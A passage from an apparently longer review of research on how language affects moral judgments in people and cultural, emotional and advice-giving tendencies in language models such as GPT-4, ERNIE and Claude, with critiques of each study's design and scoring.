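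Muda and colleagues found that Polish speakers were less concerned with both moral rules and outcomes in English than in Polish. A later study with other languages had similar results. But neither study found the usual shift in the standard dilemmas, so they can't directly explain it. Nadarevic and colleagues add that people who misunderstood some of the dilemmas would also seem to care less about both rules and outcomes.

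In their own experiment, Bialek and colleagues asked 103 Chagga speakers in Tanzania to rate a man who sacrifices one villager to save five from a stampede. Participants rated him about one point more moral on a ten-point scale in Swahili than in Chagga. They had learned Swahili outside the classroom, so the effect may not be limited to languages learned at school. But the experiment can't separate the two inclinations, because participants rated only a man who made the sacrifice and may simply have been more lenient in Swahili.

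Process dissociation also doesn't account for a reluctance to act. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five requires action and obeying the rule against killing requires none, so someone who prefers not to act will look deontological. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, illustrate this by reversing the dilemma. A man is about to fall in front of the train, and his fall would stop it and save the five, but you could grab his arm. Someone who wouldn't push him in the original version and wouldn't grab him in this one may prefer to do nothing.

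The CNI model also measures this preference for inaction (I), along with sensitivity to consequences (C) and to norms (N). Researchers write four versions of each dilemma, varying whether a norm forbids an action or calls for it and whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms. For example, a hospital director could give a student a drug that will kill her but stop a virus from spreading. The virus is deadly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in another. People are sensitive to consequences if their answers change when only the consequences do, and sensitive to norms if their answers change when only the norm does. Their preference for inaction is their tendency to choose not to act regardless of consequences or norms.

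Results from this model are inconsistent. Białek and colleagues tested Polish speakers in four foreign languages in 2019 and found less sensitivity to both consequences and norms. Hennig and Hütter, using a variant of the model, found less sensitivity to norms only. Nadarevic and colleagues found no reliable change in their first experiment and more sensitivity to consequences in their second, where the model fitted the answers poorly. Only this last result suggests that people care more about outcomes in a foreign language.

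### Whether the choices are more rational

Keysar and colleagues concluded that people think more systematically in a foreign language. Dias Costa accepts that people choose differently but rejects this interpretation for moral dilemmas. She argues that calling it more rational to sacrifice one person to save five assumes that people should choose by the number of lives saved, which is what utilitarians and their opponents disagree about. She also argues that emotions help people notice what matters morally. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion can seem detached and rational but struggle with social and moral decisions.

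Dias Costa's own explanation is that moral reasoning takes more effort in a foreign language, and that some reasons are harder to express than others. People can easily say in any language that one person died so that five could live, but they find it harder to explain why killing differs from letting die, or why we may not trade one person's life for other people's. Someone who struggles to put an objection into words may give it up and count lives instead. Dias Costa imagines a hospital ethics meeting about ending a patient's life support, held in English through an interpreter. The committee talks about probabilities and bed-days, which translate quickly, but hears the mother's account of duty and promises late and in fragments.

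The evidence for this is indirect. Dias Costa cites a study in which groups discussing a dilemma gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, with no change in the weight they gave to norms. She infers that arguments about outcomes are easier to put into words. But in most footbridge experiments, participants only tick an answer and don't have to explain it. She also cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies, which found that making people think more or less hard had no reliable effect on their choices in such dilemmas.

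She replies that her claim is about people's reasons, which those studies rarely recorded. If she is right, people who find a foreign language harder to read should give thinner justifications even when they make the same choice as everyone else. Native speakers should also give thinner justifications when a second task distracts them. She proposes a scoring scheme for testing this but presents no new data.

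Her argument against greater rationality applies less well to the disease problem. Whatever someone thinks about sacrificing one person for five, there is no good reason to prefer a medicine when its results are given as survivors and reject it when the same results are given as deaths. Being less influenced by the wording is an improvement, but it could come from reacting less to words such as "die" rather than from reasoning better.

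## GPT and ERNIE answering cultural psychology tests in Chinese and English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, applied a crossed design like that of Costa and colleagues to language models. They gave the same psychological tests in Chinese and English to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. If using a language elicits the tendencies of its culture, both models should give more typically Chinese answers in Chinese, but if familiarity with the language matters, they should shift in opposite directions.

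The tests cover social orientation and cognitive style. People with an independent social orientation put their own goals first, while people with an interdependent one give more weight to the group. Analytic thinkers focus on individual things and formal logic, while holistic thinkers pay more attention to context. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), an analytic thinker might blame a colleague's mistake on the colleague, and a holistic thinker might blame the workload or unclear instructions. Psychologists have found that Americans are on average more independent and analytic than Chinese people.

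Three of the social orientation tasks were rating scales, with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". In a fourth, the models chose among pairs of circles, from separate to almost completely overlapping, to show how close a person is to family or colleagues. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes the tasks for cognitive style. The models judged whether personality or circumstances caused people's behaviour in short stories. They estimated the chance of future changes, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults. They also judged arguments with a valid form and an absurd conclusion, such as "All things made of plants are healthy, and cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy."

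Lu and colleagues ran each measure 100 times in each language, starting a new conversation every time. In Chinese, both models agreed more with collectivist statements, chose circles with more overlap, gave more weight to circumstances and expected more change. They were also more likely to reject the argument about cigarettes. The differences were medium to large by the standards of psychology.

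A model might also reject a valid argument because it reasons poorly in the language of the test. That could explain GPT-4's answers in Chinese, but then ERNIE should have done worse in English. The agreement between the two models is therefore the strongest part of the evidence, though it would be weaker if ERNIE, like some other Chinese models, learned mostly from English text.

### Slogans and a Chinese persona

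Lu and colleagues also asked for advice on insurance slogans. One slogan was "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." The other began "Your family's future, your promise." According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT favoured the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the individual one when asked in English.

This could matter to a company that relies on such advice, but it doesn't show that GPT had taken on a Chinese outlook. A request in Chinese suggests that the customers are Chinese, and a good American advertising consultant might also recommend the family slogan for Chinese customers.

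Lu and colleagues also tested prompts that stayed in English but added "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more interdependent and holistic, much like the usual answers in Chinese. These analyses, which the researchers call exploratory, suggest that the models could draw on the same knowledge of Chinese people in either language, and that a Chinese prompt may work partly as a hint about whose answers to give. Human participants may take the language of a questionnaire as a similar hint about who will read it.

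Lu and colleagues attribute the differences to patterns in the training text and don't claim that the models have a culture as people do. They tested a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and warn against assuming that other models would behave the same way.

### Eight newer models

Sun and Wang (2025) object in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* that Lu and colleagues used only two models and 4 to 12 questions per task. A hundred runs of the same questions show how consistently a model answers them, but not whether it would answer other questions on the same theme in the same way. Many of the scales are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

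Sun and Wang tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). Their four main experiments each had 30 to 60 items, given in both Chinese and English. They found no overall effect of language in any of the four.

Some individual models did give different ratings in Chinese and English. In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, while those of GPT and ERNIE were about 0.18 points lower. When predicting how relationships would develop, GPT gave higher ratings in Chinese and Kimi gave lower ones. Seven of about 32 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Language therefore seems to have had some effect, but its direction varied by model and by test.

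Sun and Wang's study was not an exact replication, since Lu and colleagues had not released their items. Sun and Wang wrote new ones based on the research Lu and colleagues cited. They also asked the models to give a reason for every answer, which may change the answer. In a sample prompt, they instructed the models to use only the information in the scenario, to assume nothing about unstated details such as cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if evidence was lacking. Instructions like these could easily suppress a cultural difference.

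The content of the tests differed too. Sun and Wang's first experiment was meant to replace the collectivism scales, but its sample item asks how likely two people in conflict are to get on better over time. That question measures belief in change more than loyalty to a group. They report one average rating per model in each language for the experiment on the causes of behaviour. If that average combines ratings of personality and circumstances as causes, a rise in one could cancel out a fall in the other.

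Their summary also mentions an instruction to respond as an average Chinese person in that experiment. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction would remove much of the difference between the languages. However, Sun and Wang report that prompts without any role gave similar results.

Sun and Wang's closest repetition of the original test was an extra task with just four items, including the original picture of overlapping circles. Only ERNIE chose differently in Chinese and English. Sun and Wang's results are good evidence that the effect does not appear in every model or every test of these themes, but weaker evidence that Lu and colleagues' findings were wrong.

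### Models as bilingual stand-ins

Much of this work relies on an assumption that Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, call the substitutive paradigm. Researchers treat a model as a stand-in for a bilingual person and expect it to switch cultural frames when the language changes, as the Hong Kong students did when they saw icons. In what the paper calls the instrumental paradigm, researchers expect a model to reflect its developers' culture.

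Hu and colleagues tested both ideas by prompting an American model, GPT-4o (first released in May 2024), and a Chinese model, ERNIE 4.5 (March 2025), in both English and Chinese. This 2 × 2 design let them compare the models, compare the languages, and check whether language affected one model more than the other. Separate image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, did the drawing tasks.

Hu and colleagues used eight tasks, four on cognitive style and four on emotion, and ran each one 100 times for every combination of origin and language. Other AI models scored the pictures and the open-ended answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not have people check a sample of these scores.

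### Excitement and calm

Ideal affect is psychologists' term for the feelings and moods people would like to have. Americans tend to value high-arousal positive feelings, such as excitement, more than East Asians do, while East Asians tend to put more value on low-arousal ones, such as calm. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* explains that excitement is less desirable in East Asian settings because it can harm social relationships.

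Hu and colleagues told the models to imagine being a person and to rate how often they would ideally like to have each of 39 feelings. On average, the models rated high-arousal positive feelings higher in English (4.52) than in Chinese (4.12), as expected from people's answers. But they also rated low-arousal positive feelings higher in English (4.93) than in Chinese (4.72), which is the opposite of the expected human pattern.

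One possible reason is a tendency to rate all pleasant feelings higher in English. Comparing the gap between calm and excitement in each language partly corrects for this. Calm is rated 0.60 points above excitement in Chinese and 0.41 points above it in English, so the gap is larger in Chinese, as it is among Chinese people. The results for the individual models make this less convincing.

| Model and prompt language | High-arousal positive | Low-arousal positive | Lead of low-arousal |
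|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 3.89 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, English | 4.11 | 4.87 | 0.76 |
| ERNIE 4.5, Chinese | 4.36 | 4.83 | 0.47 |
| ERNIE 4.5, English | 4.93 | 5.00 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o's ratings rose by about the same amount for calm and excitement. ERNIE accounts for the whole change in the lead, but its rating for calm in English was already at the top of the scale, so it couldn't have risen further even if the rating for excitement had. These results look more like a general rise in positive ratings than a switch between Chinese and American ideals.

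In another task, the question was "What is your ideal state?" Answers in English averaged 1.50 high-arousal positive words and 2.83 low-arousal ones, compared with 0.44 and 1.90 in Chinese. Hu and colleagues interpret this as greater emotional wordiness in English. But raw counts are a poor measure here because longer answers can contain more words of every kind, and Nguyen and Tieu found that prompt language can considerably change answer length.

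The proportions are closer to the human pattern, with high-arousal words making up 35% of these positive words in English and 19% in Chinese. But GPT-4o averaged only 0.06 high-arousal words per answer across the two languages, so nearly all of them came from ERNIE. Since this question didn't ask the models to imagine being a person, GPT-4o may have answered as software with no feelings to describe.

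English training text may also be more emotionally intense than Chinese text. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) compares US posts on Twitter/X with posts on the Chinese site Weibo and finds higher arousal in the American posts, both positive and negative. A model that learned from text like this might well express more excitement in English. It is less clear why its English answers would also favor more calm.

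### Smiles and imagined successes

Hu and colleagues also showed the models pairs of faces, one with a bigger smile, and asked which was happier, calmer or more excited, and which they would rather be. In the picture task, the image generators drew a person succeeding or failing at an important goal. The table gives the results by prompt language.

| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Human pattern |
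|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger smile is ideal | 65% | 73% | Higher for Americans |
| Bigger smile is happier | 86% | 93% | Higher for Americans |
| Bigger smile is more excited | 82% | 87% | No difference |
| Bigger smile is calmer | 25% | 22% | No difference |
| Success pictures, high-arousal positive | 105 | 87 | More from Americans |
| Success pictures, low-arousal positive | 12 | 31 | More from East Asians |
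| Failure pictures, high-arousal negative | 19 | 15 | More from Americans |
| Failure pictures, low-arousal negative | 23 | 75 | More from East Asians |

The choices between faces mostly match the human pattern. English prompts made the models more likely to pick the bigger smile as the face they preferred and as the happier one. The small difference between languages in which face they picked as calmer was not statistically reliable. GPT-4o picked the bigger smile as calmer 46% of the time, compared with 1% for ERNIE. GPT-4o's rate is close to chance, so it may have had trouble with the question or the pictures, which is a reason for some caution about the results.

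English prompts produced more drawings of calm successes and sad failures than Chinese prompts did, although both are supposed to be typical of East Asians. The generator's country of origin fit the human pattern better than the prompt language did. DALL-E 3 produced more excited successes than iRAG-1.0 (113 against 79) and far fewer calm ones (2 against 41).

These pictures are weak evidence about GPT-4o and ERNIE because other systems drew them. The scoring is also a problem because Hu and colleagues wrote the scoring instructions in the same language as the original prompt. If a model scores energy differently in Chinese than in English, two identical pictures could get different scores. Using the same instructions, in one language, for every picture would have avoided this.

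### Averages that hide opposite shifts

On cognitive style, the models matched the human pattern most clearly when responding to a story about a coworker who kept arriving late. They rated ten possible causes, some to do with the individual and others with the group. They rated individual causes higher in English than in Chinese (4.74 against 4.68) and group causes higher in Chinese than in English (3.05 against 2.93). Both differences are small, and only ERNIE shifted reliably on the individual causes.

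Chinese prompts also led the image generators to put more objects in their landscapes, as East Asians tend to do, but not to draw higher horizons. When the language models described a scene, however, they mentioned more background objects in English. Hu and colleagues call this a cultural reversal because East Asians typically pay more attention to the background. Most of the difference came from ERNIE, which mentioned 13.06 objects in English and 11.56 in Chinese. As Hu and colleagues suggest, longer English descriptions could easily produce that result.

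In the most interesting result, language seemed to make no difference. The models did a version of Ji and colleagues' grouping task, with items such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians tend to prefer relational pairs, such as the seagull with the sky, and a higher score means more of these pairs. The average score was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English.

GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese (8.90) than in English (7.30), in line with the human pattern, while ERNIE scored lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78). Hu and colleagues discuss ERNIE's reversal as evidence against frame switching, but they do not discuss GPT-4o's shift in the expected direction.

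Each model made more relational pairs in what was probably its less familiar language. We can use the same calculation as for the footbridge dilemma, where *F* is the effect of using a foreign language and *S* is now the effect of using Chinese. For GPT-4o, switching to Chinese gives *F* + *S* = 1.60. For ERNIE, switching to English gives *F* − *S* = 1.48, so *F* is 1.54 and *S* is 0.06.

This pattern is not enough to conclude that the models showed a foreign-language effect. It was picked out from many results, and Baidu may have trained ERNIE on a lot of English. Ji and colleagues' participants from Mainland China and Taiwan also made fewer relational pairs in English, their later language, not more. Still, averaging concealed two opposite shifts, as it can in groups of bicultural people.

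### The assistant persona

ERNIE gave low-arousal positive feelings the highest rating in all 100 English runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. They argue that this training taught ERNIE to play a cheerful assistant that gives every good thing the highest rating, and that this persona hides any cultural tendencies it learned in pretraining. They call this effect "service persona camouflage".

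Post-training could plausibly explain the uniform answers. If developers do most of it in English, the persona might be strongest in English, and both models did give higher positive ratings in that language. But Hu and colleagues tested only finished assistants. To show that post-training caused the uniform answers, they would have needed to test the same model before and after it.

The lack of variance is also less strange than in a human experiment, because running one model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people once. And it is sensible to answer "as often as possible" when asked how often you would like to feel calm in an ideal world.

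A model can also repeat an answer that isn't cheerful. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, asked DeepSeek-V3 to rate how depressed a friend seemed, based on a short message. It gave a rating of 40 out of 100 in all 200 Chinese runs, but its English ratings varied. An eager-to-please persona doesn't obviously explain a rating of 40.

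*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares a Llama model at four stages of training, from text predictor to finished assistant, which is a comparison Hu and colleagues lacked. At each stage, the model answered survey questions in the role of people from different countries. The paper concludes that post-training erases variation between cultures. This supports the general idea behind the persona explanation, although the test varied the persona instead of the prompt language.

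However, post-training doesn't affect every model the same way. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Post-training made Llama more likely to put preferences first, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms. Each model's answers might therefore become more uniform without all the models becoming alike.

### Whether models have a "machine culture"

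Hu and colleagues conclude that neither paradigm works, and propose that models have a "machine culture" instead. They use this term for regularities in a model's output that come from its training, not for beliefs or values that the model holds. They expect these regularities to blend contradictory tendencies from many cultures and to change with the prompt.

Their results count against the simplest version of frame switching, in which a Chinese prompt reliably makes any model answer more like a Chinese person. By their scoring, the effect of language matched the human pattern on 8 of 18 measures, contradicted it on 7 and was absent on 3.

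The results look more favorable to frame switching when the image generators are excluded. Of the 12 measures that GPT-4o and ERNIE answered themselves, 7 matched the frame switching predictions, 4 contradicted them and 1 showed no difference. Three of the four contradictions could come from longer or more positive answers in English. But so could some of the matches, such as the higher ratings for excitement, so it would be unfair to discount only the contradictions.

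The conclusion about model origin is weaker because it rests on only one model from each country. GPT-4o and ERNIE differ in their training data, post-training and much else besides country of origin. Psychologists wouldn't judge the influence of American and Chinese culture by testing one American and one Chinese person, however many times each answered.

Testing only two languages also makes an effect of English hard to interpret. It could come from the association of English with American culture, or from English supplying the largest share of most models' training text. Adding languages such as Spanish and Japanese would help to separate those explanations. Hu and colleagues also used one wording for each task, and they acknowledge that models can be very sensitive to wording.

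It is also unclear whether a human bilingual would pass this test. Hu and colleagues compared the models with typical differences between people in different countries, not with bilinguals who did all eight tasks in both languages. Studies by Ji and colleagues and by Yang and Bond found that bilinguals don't always switch as expected either. Mixed results therefore don't establish that models differ in kind from bilinguals.

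The term "machine culture" doesn't yet explain the patterns, though it may be a reasonable name for them. A theory that predicts contradictory and unstable answers fits almost any result. It would be more useful if it predicted which test results would shift, in which direction and in which models.

### Other questionnaires and later models

Later work has mostly used other measures instead of repeating Lu and colleagues' tests. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a survey that scores countries on six cultural dimensions, including individualism. They gave it to four versions of GPT and two of DeepSeek in English and Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese persona or none. For each condition, they added up how far the model's scores were from those of the United States and from those of China.

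GPT-4.1's scores came close to China's when the prompt was in Chinese. The scores of GPT-5, from August 2025, were close to those of the United States in English and somewhat less close in Chinese, but never near China's. Both DeepSeek models scored closer to the United States than to China in every condition, despite their Chinese origin. Across all six models, changing the prompt from English to Chinese reduced the distance to China by 15%, while adding a Chinese persona to the English prompt reduced it by 30%.

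Each condition had only 20 completed surveys, and the researchers used a setting that makes answers very random. Oddly, without a persona, GPT-4's answers in English were closer to China's than to those of the United States. These numbers are therefore a rough guide, but a larger study supports the finding about personas. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, gave 63 survey questions to 10 models in 11 languages. Naming a culture brought answers closer to those of people in the country than asking in its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English.

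Even then, all the models remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Since Japan is among them, a model's default answers may not be simply American or Western.

Other tests have found small or inconsistent effects of language. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that GPT and DeepSeek each differed between English and Chinese on two cultural dimensions, but most other comparisons showed no reliable difference. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) examines how people understand words like "this" and "that", including from another person's point of view. Chinese speakers switched between points of view more easily than English speakers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in the two languages differed by no more than six percentage points in any of four conditions.

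These tests all use set questions, and language may have more effect on how a model talks to people. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, analyses 309,815 real conversations with three newer Claude models in 20 languages. After adjusting for topic, task and the values users expressed, the researchers found that Claude emphasised warmth most in Hindi and Arabic, and rigour most in English and Russian.

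This doesn't fit easily with the idea that a cheerful assistant persona is strongest in English. However, warmth towards a user is different from a high rating for excitement, and Claude may differ from GPT-4o and ERNIE. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. The analysis doesn't compare Claude with people, so it can't show whether Claude's warmth in Hindi resembles that of Hindi speakers or comes from something else in its training, such as a smaller amount of Hindi text.

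## Emotion questions and personal advice put to models in several languages

*Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models had learned how emotions differ between cultures. The study used English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and paid special attention to pride and shame. Psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, and regard shame more negatively.

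Havaldar and colleagues began with XLM-RoBERTa, an older kind of model that turns phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how much the meanings differ. They measured the distance from each of 271 emotion words to the others in each language, then checked whether the distances agreed between languages. The English and Japanese distances had an average correlation of 0.06 in models trained on a single language and 0.49 in the multilingual model. They concluded that joint training had made the distances between Japanese words more like those between English words.

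Culture may not explain all of that difference, because separately trained networks also differ for other reasons. Even the Japanese layouts in the Japanese-only and multilingual models had a correlation of just 0.33. The emotions also came from an English list, which left out any Japanese emotion without an English name.

On the map, English pride was slightly more pleasant than Japanese pride and English shame slightly less pleasant than Japanese shame, as expected, but English pride was not more arousing. The researchers also gave GPT-3 sentences such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers" and calculated how likely the model was to continue with "I feel proud" or "I feel embarrassed". Across six situations, they found no consistent tendency towards pride in English or shame in Japanese. This comparison is rough, since a sentence's probability also depends on how many other ways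 there are to say the same thing in that language. It would have been fairer to compare "proud" with "embarrassed" within each language first, much as Toivo and Scheepers did with arousing and calm words.

The title's claim about culture is based largely on a small study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models answered 19 questions, such as how you would feel if guests kept their shoes on in your home. Some prompts were in English and included a line such as "You live in Japan". Others were in Japanese and didn't name a country. Two fluent speakers of each language rated how closely the answers matched what a native speaker would say. Answers to Chinese and Japanese prompts got lower ratings than answers to English prompts that named China or Japan. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 responded to Japanese prompts like "an American fluent in Japanese" who didn't know the culture.

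A translation problem may explain the study's main example. When asked in English about confronting a friend in the friend's home, GPT-4 wrote that it would feel nervous and anxious, but in Japanese it wrote that this would be fun and exciting. The Japanese question used the word *taiketsu*, which usually means a showdown or contest, so GPT-4 may have answered as if the question were about a game. The raters also gave a single score for language and culture together, so stiff Japanese could lower the score of an answer that had the right emotion.

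### What an emotion question measures

Havaldar and colleagues told the models to answer like a human capable of feelings, then scored the answers against what speakers of each language expected. Although the answers began with "I would feel", the test measured how well the models predicted other people's feelings. Predicting a feeling is different from reporting one's own, and both are different from writing in an emotional style, as a model does when it gives warm or stern advice. Panayiotou's bilingual listeners reported their own reactions to the young man in her story. In either language, they could also have guessed how other Greeks would react, even if they didn't react that way themselves.

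Many prompts blur these differences by giving the model a persona. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) includes answers about relatives who try to stop someone from studying psychology because of its low status. A model playing an Indian reported pride, one playing a Somali frustration, and one playing a Swede respect. The Indian answer begins "As a proud Indian", which sounds more like a stereotype than a reaction to the relatives. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) had models play people, such as a white American who has passed an exam, and rate how strongly they would show shame through gestures or facial expressions. A person can feel ashamed and hide it, so even an accurate rating might not reflect how ashamed the person feels.

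None of the experiments below tests whether a model has feelings of its own, and neither written answers nor internal emotion directions could settle that.

### Mixed feelings in Japanese and English

In 2010, Miyamoto, Uchida and Ellsworth reported that Japanese people had more mixed feelings than Americans about their own successes. In *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey*, Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) gave five models a version of the 2010 survey 80 times in English and 80 times in Japanese. ChatGPT wrote new situations for this version, such as getting a promotion while a colleague gets a warning.

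Dudy and colleagues checked whether five models reproduced seven differences between Japanese and American people. Four models each matched three of the differences and reversed three, while GPT-3.5 matched four and reversed two. No model matched people on the measure closest to the original finding, whether positive and negative feelings occurred together more in Japanese, though the human difference was weak too. The models did better with one mixture, being happy while afraid of causing trouble for others. Four of the five rated it higher in Japanese, but GPT-4 rated it lower.

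Dudy and colleagues also told the models to answer as a Japanese or an American participant, and gave each instruction in both languages. This separates the effect of the persona from the effect of the prompt language, which Havaldar and colleagues' design did not do. The language usually changed the answers more than the persona's nationality did. With GPT-3.5, for example, the Japanese and American personas gave statistically similar answers to the English survey on four of the seven measures. When the persona stayed the same and the language changed, the answers were not statistically similar on any measure.

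But a large change can move answers further from people's, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that naming a culture brought answers closer to people's than using its language did. In Dudy and colleagues' study, adding a persona changed the answers even when its nationality matched the survey's language. Having any persona seems to have mattered more than whether it was Japanese or American, so comparing the two personas understates their effect.

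### Right answers in six languages

Havaldar and colleagues' conclusion now looks too simple, even for GPT-4, because Lu and colleagues later found that Chinese prompts shifted the model's answers in a typically Chinese direction on other tests. Researchers have also built much larger tests and compared models with people in particular countries.

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 questions in English for *CULEMO*, about situations such as not tipping a waiter or having an arranged marriage. They translated the questions into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish, and native speakers checked the translations. For every question, at least five people from each of six countries chose one of six labels (joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral), and the majority's choice in each country counted as the correct answer there. Germany and India had the same correct answer for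 only 29% of questions, while the most similar pairs of countries agreed on 55%.

The prompts told the model which country it lived in and asked which emotion it felt. For the United States, where the prompt was always in English, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models for the other countries.

| Country and local language | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, local | Gemini 1.5 Flash, English | Gemini 1.5 Flash, local | Ministral 8B, English | Ministral 8B, local |
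|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Arabic | 55% | 48% | 56% | 56% | 61% | 6% |
| Germany, German | 51% | 50% | 46% | 48% | 58% | 72% |
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 54% | 29% | 51% | 51% | 49% | 23% |
| India, Hindi | 40% | 40% | 41% | 41% | 39% | 19% |
| Mexico, Spanish | 64% | 65% | 62% | 64% | 57% | 32% |

English helped most where a model seemed to handle the local language poorly. If GPT-4 misreads an Amharic question or picks the wrong Amharic emotion word, it will answer wrongly even if it has learned how Ethiopians tend to feel. Ministral scored 6% in Arabic, well below the 17% expected from random guessing among six options, so it probably wasn't producing usable answers. Gemini, which had no such trouble, did about equally well in English and the local languages.

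Naming the country in the prompt did little to raise accuracy, even though the use of Arabic or Spanish doesn't show which of many countries a question is about. For GPT-4, naming the country raised accuracy by 0 to 6 percentage points in English prompts, while the effect in local-language prompts ranged from a 1-point fall to a 5-point rise. (Belay and colleagues mention a 21-point gain for GPT-4 in Hindi, but their tables show 41% without the country and 40% with it.) Much of the advantage of English prompts that name a country therefore seems to come from the use of English.

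GPT-4 sometimes gave the same answer whichever country the prompt named. It answered "anger" to an arranged marriage for all six countries, although most respondents in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose "neutral".

The scores also depend heavily on how often a model answers "neutral". In Germany, "neutral" was the correct answer to 87% of the questions, so a program that always gave that answer would have outscored every model. The same program would have scored 58% for the UAE, more than GPT-4 or Gemini. Ministral's high score in German may therefore come from answering "neutral" often rather than from knowing much about Germans. The German participants may also have chosen "neutral" more readily than others, without feeling less emotion.

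*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on situations that should produce different emotions in different cultures. It has 10,962 items in seven languages, with 14 emotions to choose from. In 17 newer models, language consistency did not guarantee a match with the emotions people reported. Havaldar and colleagues' concern therefore remains, and the evidence for it is now much better. However, Dai and colleagues used AI models' guesses to find situations that divide cultures before asking people for the correct answers, so the test may miss differences the models did not predict.

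### Models told to be bilingual

Researchers can also give a model a bilingual persona. In *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 judged whether words were positive or negative. The researchers took English words that people had already rated and translated them into Dutch and Chinese. They compared monolingual Dutch or Chinese personas, described in their own language, with bilingual personas that also spoke English, described in English.

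With the bilingual persona, Qwen's agreement with the English ratings of Dutch words rose from 21% to 68%, but Llama's fell from 56% to 50%. For Chinese words, agreement fell in both models, from 36% to 26% in Qwen and from 87% to 83% in Llama. The instructions changed from Dutch or Chinese to English along with the persona, so we can't conclude that Qwen's closer agreement on Dutch words came from picking up English associations, as it might in a human bilingual.

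The scoring is also a problem. Guessing between two options would have given Qwen about 50%, so its 21% suggests that many answers were in the wrong form. The researchers note that they marked "joyful" as wrong when the expected answer was "positive". English instructions may simply have made Qwen more likely to use the expected word.

Some apparent cultural differences could also be mistakes about meaning. When prompted in Chinese, Qwen often judged the word for "worm" positive, which the researchers relate to how words sound to speakers of each language. But they spell that word *qu*, without a tone mark, and *qu* can also mean "go". If Qwen was given only that spelling, it may not have interpreted the word as "worm".

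### Advice in a language and advice from a persona

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compares the effects of language and persona on personal advice. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 600 questions from an English-language forum, divided equally between work, friends, relationships and family. The experiment covered English and 12 other languages, including Japanese, Arabic, Swedish and Portuguese.

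In the native-language version for Korean, for example, a model received the question in Korean, answered in Korean and then translated its answer into English. In the persona version, it received the original English question and was told to answer in English as a native Korean speaker. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including social attunement (attention to people's feelings and relationships).

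In a separate task, the models chose one of three actions. Confrontation means raising the problem directly with the other person or an authority. Disengagement means reducing or pausing contact. Redirection means handling the problem less directly, such as by proposing a compromise or finding a mediator.

One question was about a boyfriend who responds to feedback by saying "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggests telling him that his action still had an effect and that the feedback is meant to improve the relationship. Its answer as the Korean persona is sterner, and tells him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. GPT-4o scored the Korean answer 5 and the persona answer 3 on both attunement and help with solving the problem. When GPT-5.5 had to choose an action, it chose redirection in Korean and confrontation as the Korean persona.

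On average, persona answers used more positive and friendly words than native-language answers, so they could sound warmer, but they were less attuned to the relationship and gave less practical guidance. Claude Sonnet 5 scored some of the answers as a check, and the average differences in style went in the same direction.

The table compares the models across all 12 languages. Attunement scores are in standard deviations relative to each model's ordinary English answers, so a negative score means the model was less attuned than in those answers.

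| Model | Attunement, native language | Attunement, persona | Chose confrontation, native language | Chose confrontation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.14 | −0.10 | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | −0.26 | −0.89 | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −0.26 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 26B | −0.44 | −0.64 | 26% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.38 | −0.88 | 46% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.40 | −0.66 | 19% | 18% |
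| Qwen 3.6 27B | −0.80 | −1.15 | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.09 | −0.14 | 31% | 32% |

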